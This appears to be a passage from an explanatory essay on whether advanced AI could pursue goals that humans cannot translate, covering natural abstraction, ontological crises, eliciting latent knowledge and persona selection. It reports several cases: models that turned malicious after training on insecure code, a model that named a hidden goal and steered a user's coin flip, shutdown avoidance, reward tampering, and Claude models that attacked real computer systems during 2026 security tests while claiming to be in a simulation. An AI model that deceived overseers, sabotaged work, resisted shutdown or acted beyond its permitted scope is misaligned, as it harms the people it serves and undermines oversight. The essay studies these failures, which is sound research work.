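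They could get some protection without a translation. If they had a good simulation of the farm, they could search it for outcomes with a very high *q* and count the healthy fish in each. This might reveal the conflict before anyone installs a pump, although nobody would know what the network was optimizing for.

The farm's objective may only lack a name. If biologists studied hundreds of outcomes and learned to predict *u* and *v* for new ones, the objective would become interpretable to humans.

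### A world made only of fields

The fish farm example assumes that there are unnamed variables. A real system might have them if it modeled the world purely as quantum fields. In modern physics, a field has a value at every point in space, and particles such as electrons are ripples in fields. With enough computing power, the system could predict the world by calculating only the fields. Its model would have no variable for a fish or a person, but it could still predict what a person would say next by calculating the fields that make up their brain and mouth.

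Such a system might have a very short goal, like maximizing some combination of field values. Physicists could write it down, since they have the concept of a field, but they couldn't tell from the formula whether the resulting world would contain any fish. As with the chess endgame tables, they would have to repeat the calculation to find out. By contrast, a goal that people find simple, such as "keep the fish healthy", would need an extremely long definition in terms of fields.

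Wentworth, who also co-wrote the theory of natural latents, describes how foreign goals could follow from a foreign model. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system's goals refer to the variables in its model of the world.
2. Human concepts have no short and faithful translation into those variables.
3. To give the system a human goal, training would therefore have to be extremely precise. It is more likely to produce a different goal that does equally well in training.
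4. The two goals come apart in situations unlike those in training.
5. A powerful system that pursues its own goal will bring such situations about.

In Wentworth's scenario, the last step ends in human extinction. He also describes a more extreme version in which human concepts have no faithful translation, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Even the instruction "do what I mean" would then fail, because the system couldn't represent what the words mean.

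Wentworth sets out this argument to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky is so pessimistic, but he doesn't accept premise 2 himself. He thinks it more likely that most human concepts can be translated into a strong AI's variables without the translations being too long, and he gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He makes a narrower claim in a comment under Wentworth's post, where he says he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, since such thoughts help predict the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, a machine that has nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He puts human values in this group, so on his view the concepts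 that matter most for a goal are the least likely to match ours.

Del Rivo doubts that a more advanced system would replace concepts for things people can perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. He thinks such a system is much more likely to develop unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts. He expects the same of specialised activities, because nobody would think of the concept of a pawn without a game to use it in, and a machine may invent many activities of its own.

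### Predicting people

The most direct objection to premise 2 is that a system surrounded by people has to predict them, and people act on human concepts. A system with no variable for what people want would be bad at predicting what they do. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq extends this to values that people profess but don't live up to. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, a machine could better predict people's clumsy attempts to explain their values if it had a clear idea of what they were trying to express.

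The quantum-field system avoids this objection only because it has unlimited computing power. A human body contains more than 10²⁷ atoms, and no machine will calculate the fields of a city full of people point by point. A real system has to use summaries, and the concepts people act on are among the most useful summaries of people. The thought experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't logically require human concepts, but it gives little reason to think real systems will lack them.

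The objection doesn't show that the network would have human goals, because a network can model a concept without aiming at it. An angler has to know that trout eat flies but doesn't want to eat flies. The fish-farm network could have another variable, *h*, that predicts perfectly which fish the owners will call healthy. It might use *h* only to predict when the owners will call a vet, and still choose its plans by *q*.

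Even a network that did aim at *h* might cause problems, because *h* has to predict what the owners will say, including their mistakes. If a coloured lamp made sick fish look healthy to them, *h* would be high under that lamp. A system that aims at the concept it uses to predict people could end up aiming at what people believe, even when they are wrong.

Defenders of natural abstraction can accept all this and still say that it helps if the network already has a variable close to the human concept. Training then only has to connect that variable to the network's choices, which is much easier than building it from nothing. Wentworth mentions "retargeting the search", in which researchers would find the part of a system that holds its goal and point it at a concept the system already has. This could work only if the system has such a part, and nobody has shown that for a large network. If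 networks do have variables close to human concepts, the debate would be less about whether a translation exists and more about which of the network's many variables training connects to its choices.

### When the model changes under the goal

A goal can also start out with a human translation and lose it later. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all. Its goal no longer gives a value to anything in the model, so the agent can't compare plans until it translates the goal into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

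His solution is to find a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The agent then scores each new state by the old value of whatever state it corresponds to:

new value of *s* = *U*(φ(*s*))

Here *U* is the original goal, written as a number for each old state. If φ links a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, the agent averages their *U* values, weighted by those probabilities.

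To find φ, de Blanc has a program look for two maps between the old and new models, one in each direction. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the new model directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. The program adjusts the maps to reduce the total disagreement.

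He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends to the ends, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and the other four locations have a value of 0, as most people would expect.

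The same map gives a less obvious answer if the agent's goal was to stand in the third location from the left. In the old corridor, this was also the second location from the right. In the new corridor, those are different places, and the map gives a value of 1 to the fourth location, which is second from the right, and only about 0.5 to the third. "Third from the left" would have been a completely correct description of the goal before the discovery and a wrong one after it. A translation that works perfectly for a system's present model may not tell us what the system will aim at once it learns more.

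De Blanc presents his method as a way to start the discussion. It works only for models with few states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since those don't change with its model. He rejects this solution because the signal is only a stand-in for what the programmers care about, and the agent may tamper with it.

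De Blanc's agents also store the goal separately from the model and switch models all at once. A neural network learns gradually, and training can adjust its goal and its model together, so it may never go through a sudden crisis. People seem to manage such changes without much trouble. For example, they still wanted warm houses after physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. De Blanc suggests studying how people do this.

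### The diamond in the vault

If a system's variables differ from ours, we may be able to build a translator. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what a security camera will show, and the system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera may look just as good as one that protects the diamond. The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict the video correctly, so it contains information about the trick.

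Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an additional part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. At least two very different reporters would do well on those:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
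- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

If people made no mistakes in the training cases, both reporters give the same answers on those cases and so have the same loss. They differ only when a trick fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

Christiano and colleagues call a simplified version of the problem "ontology identification". The predictor's model is a set of variables linked by probabilities, and the task is to find out how they correspond to human ones. Suppose people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. Once someone knows which variables are which, the translator could easily check every point until it finds the diamond, then see whether that point lies inside the vault or the bag.

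They describe several ways in which the predictor's variables might not match ours. The predictor might use lower-level variables, such as atoms where people think of solid objects. It might use higher-level ones, and predict how a society behaves from principles about the spread of ideas, without reference to what any individual believes. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people might not even recognise them as abstractions. They point to language models, where researchers recognise some of the internal structure but not much of the rest.

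Penalising complicated reporters might not make training favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. But as the predictor grows, the translator may keep getting more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. To count the people in a room, for instance, a translator would need more and more steps if the predictor represented the room as molecules, then atoms, then fields. Beyond some point, the human simulator would be the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computing time was more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they didn't find a penalty that always works.

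They say that if an agent cares about something that is simple in its own model, even people who had that model couldn't tell whether its plans were dangerous. The owners of the fish farm are in this position. With a direct translator, they wouldn't learn what *q* means, but they could learn that outcome E leaves only 10% of the fish healthy, and then reject the plan. People may therefore be able to judge the consequences of an objective they can't translate, as long as they can get honest answers about things they have concepts for.

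### Goals borrowed from characters

Language models are the systems most likely to have goals that people can understand, because they learn from human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that, to predict text well, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of character, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. If so, a chatbot's goals are roughly those of a character in a story. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

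This explains some puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, it didn't. The first kind of training suggests a character who secretly sabotages code and is probably malicious, while the second suggests one who is just following instructions. In GPT-4o, one of the models with the broader problem, researchers found an internal feature they could use to strengthen or weaken the harmful behaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

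In another case, researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is a standard goal for dangerous machines in stories about AI.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. In between, it might contain a simple router that decides which character answers. If training rewarded keeping users in conversation, the router could learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The whole system would then work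 to keep users talking even if none of its characters had that goal, though people could easily state the goal.

One experiment does not fit easily with the simplest version of their account. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a probability question and a plan to poison a city's water. In 88% of the model's completions, the coin landed on the side that led to the probability question, and in 1% it landed on the other side. The version without later training usually showed no such preference. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues say that either the shoggoth or the operating-system view can explain this. Either way, people can easily understand the preference itself.

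Marks and colleagues also admit that the evidence may be biased towards their account. Features left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find more of them. And networks that learn chess or Go from random weights become goal-directed without any characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues think their account might become less accurate if developers do much more of the later training, or train AI on unfamiliar material such as industrial sensor data and genomes. Their account gives a good reason to expect today's chatbots to have goals that humans can interpret, but no reason to expect such goals in something like the fish-farm network.

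### Motives that look familiar

Pierucci and colleagues are less confident that familiar motives explain the behaviour of even language models. Safety tests look for behaviour that people have already named, such as deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. A model might avoid being shut down because of an internal variable that combines how closely people are watching, which tools it has, how uncertain it is and how much of the task remains. Someone who called this "self-preservation" might describe the model's behaviour on the test correctly but mispredict what it would do if one of these factors changed. The variable needn't be a goal, and a utility function fitted to the model's choices wouldn't reveal it.

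They think that such variables may be more likely in systems that learn to cooperate with one another, because training would reward whatever messages and representations are useful to the other systems, whether or not people can follow them. In earlier experiments, some groups of artificial agents invented a code that people found hard to interpret and used it to solve their task almost perfectly. However, people had chosen the task itself and understood it.

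Their most recent example involves Claude models that attacked real computer systems during misconfigured security tests in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks didn't reliably stop. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues say that this isn't evidence of a representation beyond human concepts. The model may have been biased, as people can be, towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

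### Evidence that would distinguish the views

The views make different predictions about what researchers should find as systems become more capable:

| View | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI has foreign goals | Human concepts become harder to find in the variables that guide a system's choices, even with better methods. Goals that match in training often come apart in new situations. |
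| Natural abstraction | Systems with different designs and non-human training data have variables from which people can easily calculate human concepts. Connecting one of these to a system's choices has the expected effect in new situations. |
| Persona selection | Goals that appear after training keep matching recognisable characters and depend on features that were present before it, even after much more training. |
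| Model-native motivations | One internal variable reliably changes a system's choices in many tasks, but every human description of it fails on new cases. |

More than one of these views could be right, because they may apply to different systems. A chatbot might borrow its goals from human characters, while a network trained on electric fields and genomes might have goals that people can't name. Natural abstraction could also hold for concepts like fish but fail for human values, as Yudkowsky suspects. The theorem about natural latents doesn't settle this, because it covers only concepts that meet its conditions.

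None of these works confirms an untranslatable objective. To do that, researchers would have to show that a network chooses between plans by a certain criterion and that people can't learn to predict that criterion. The Sokoban network has no known criterion, and the double-pendulum network's unnamed variables don't guide any choices.
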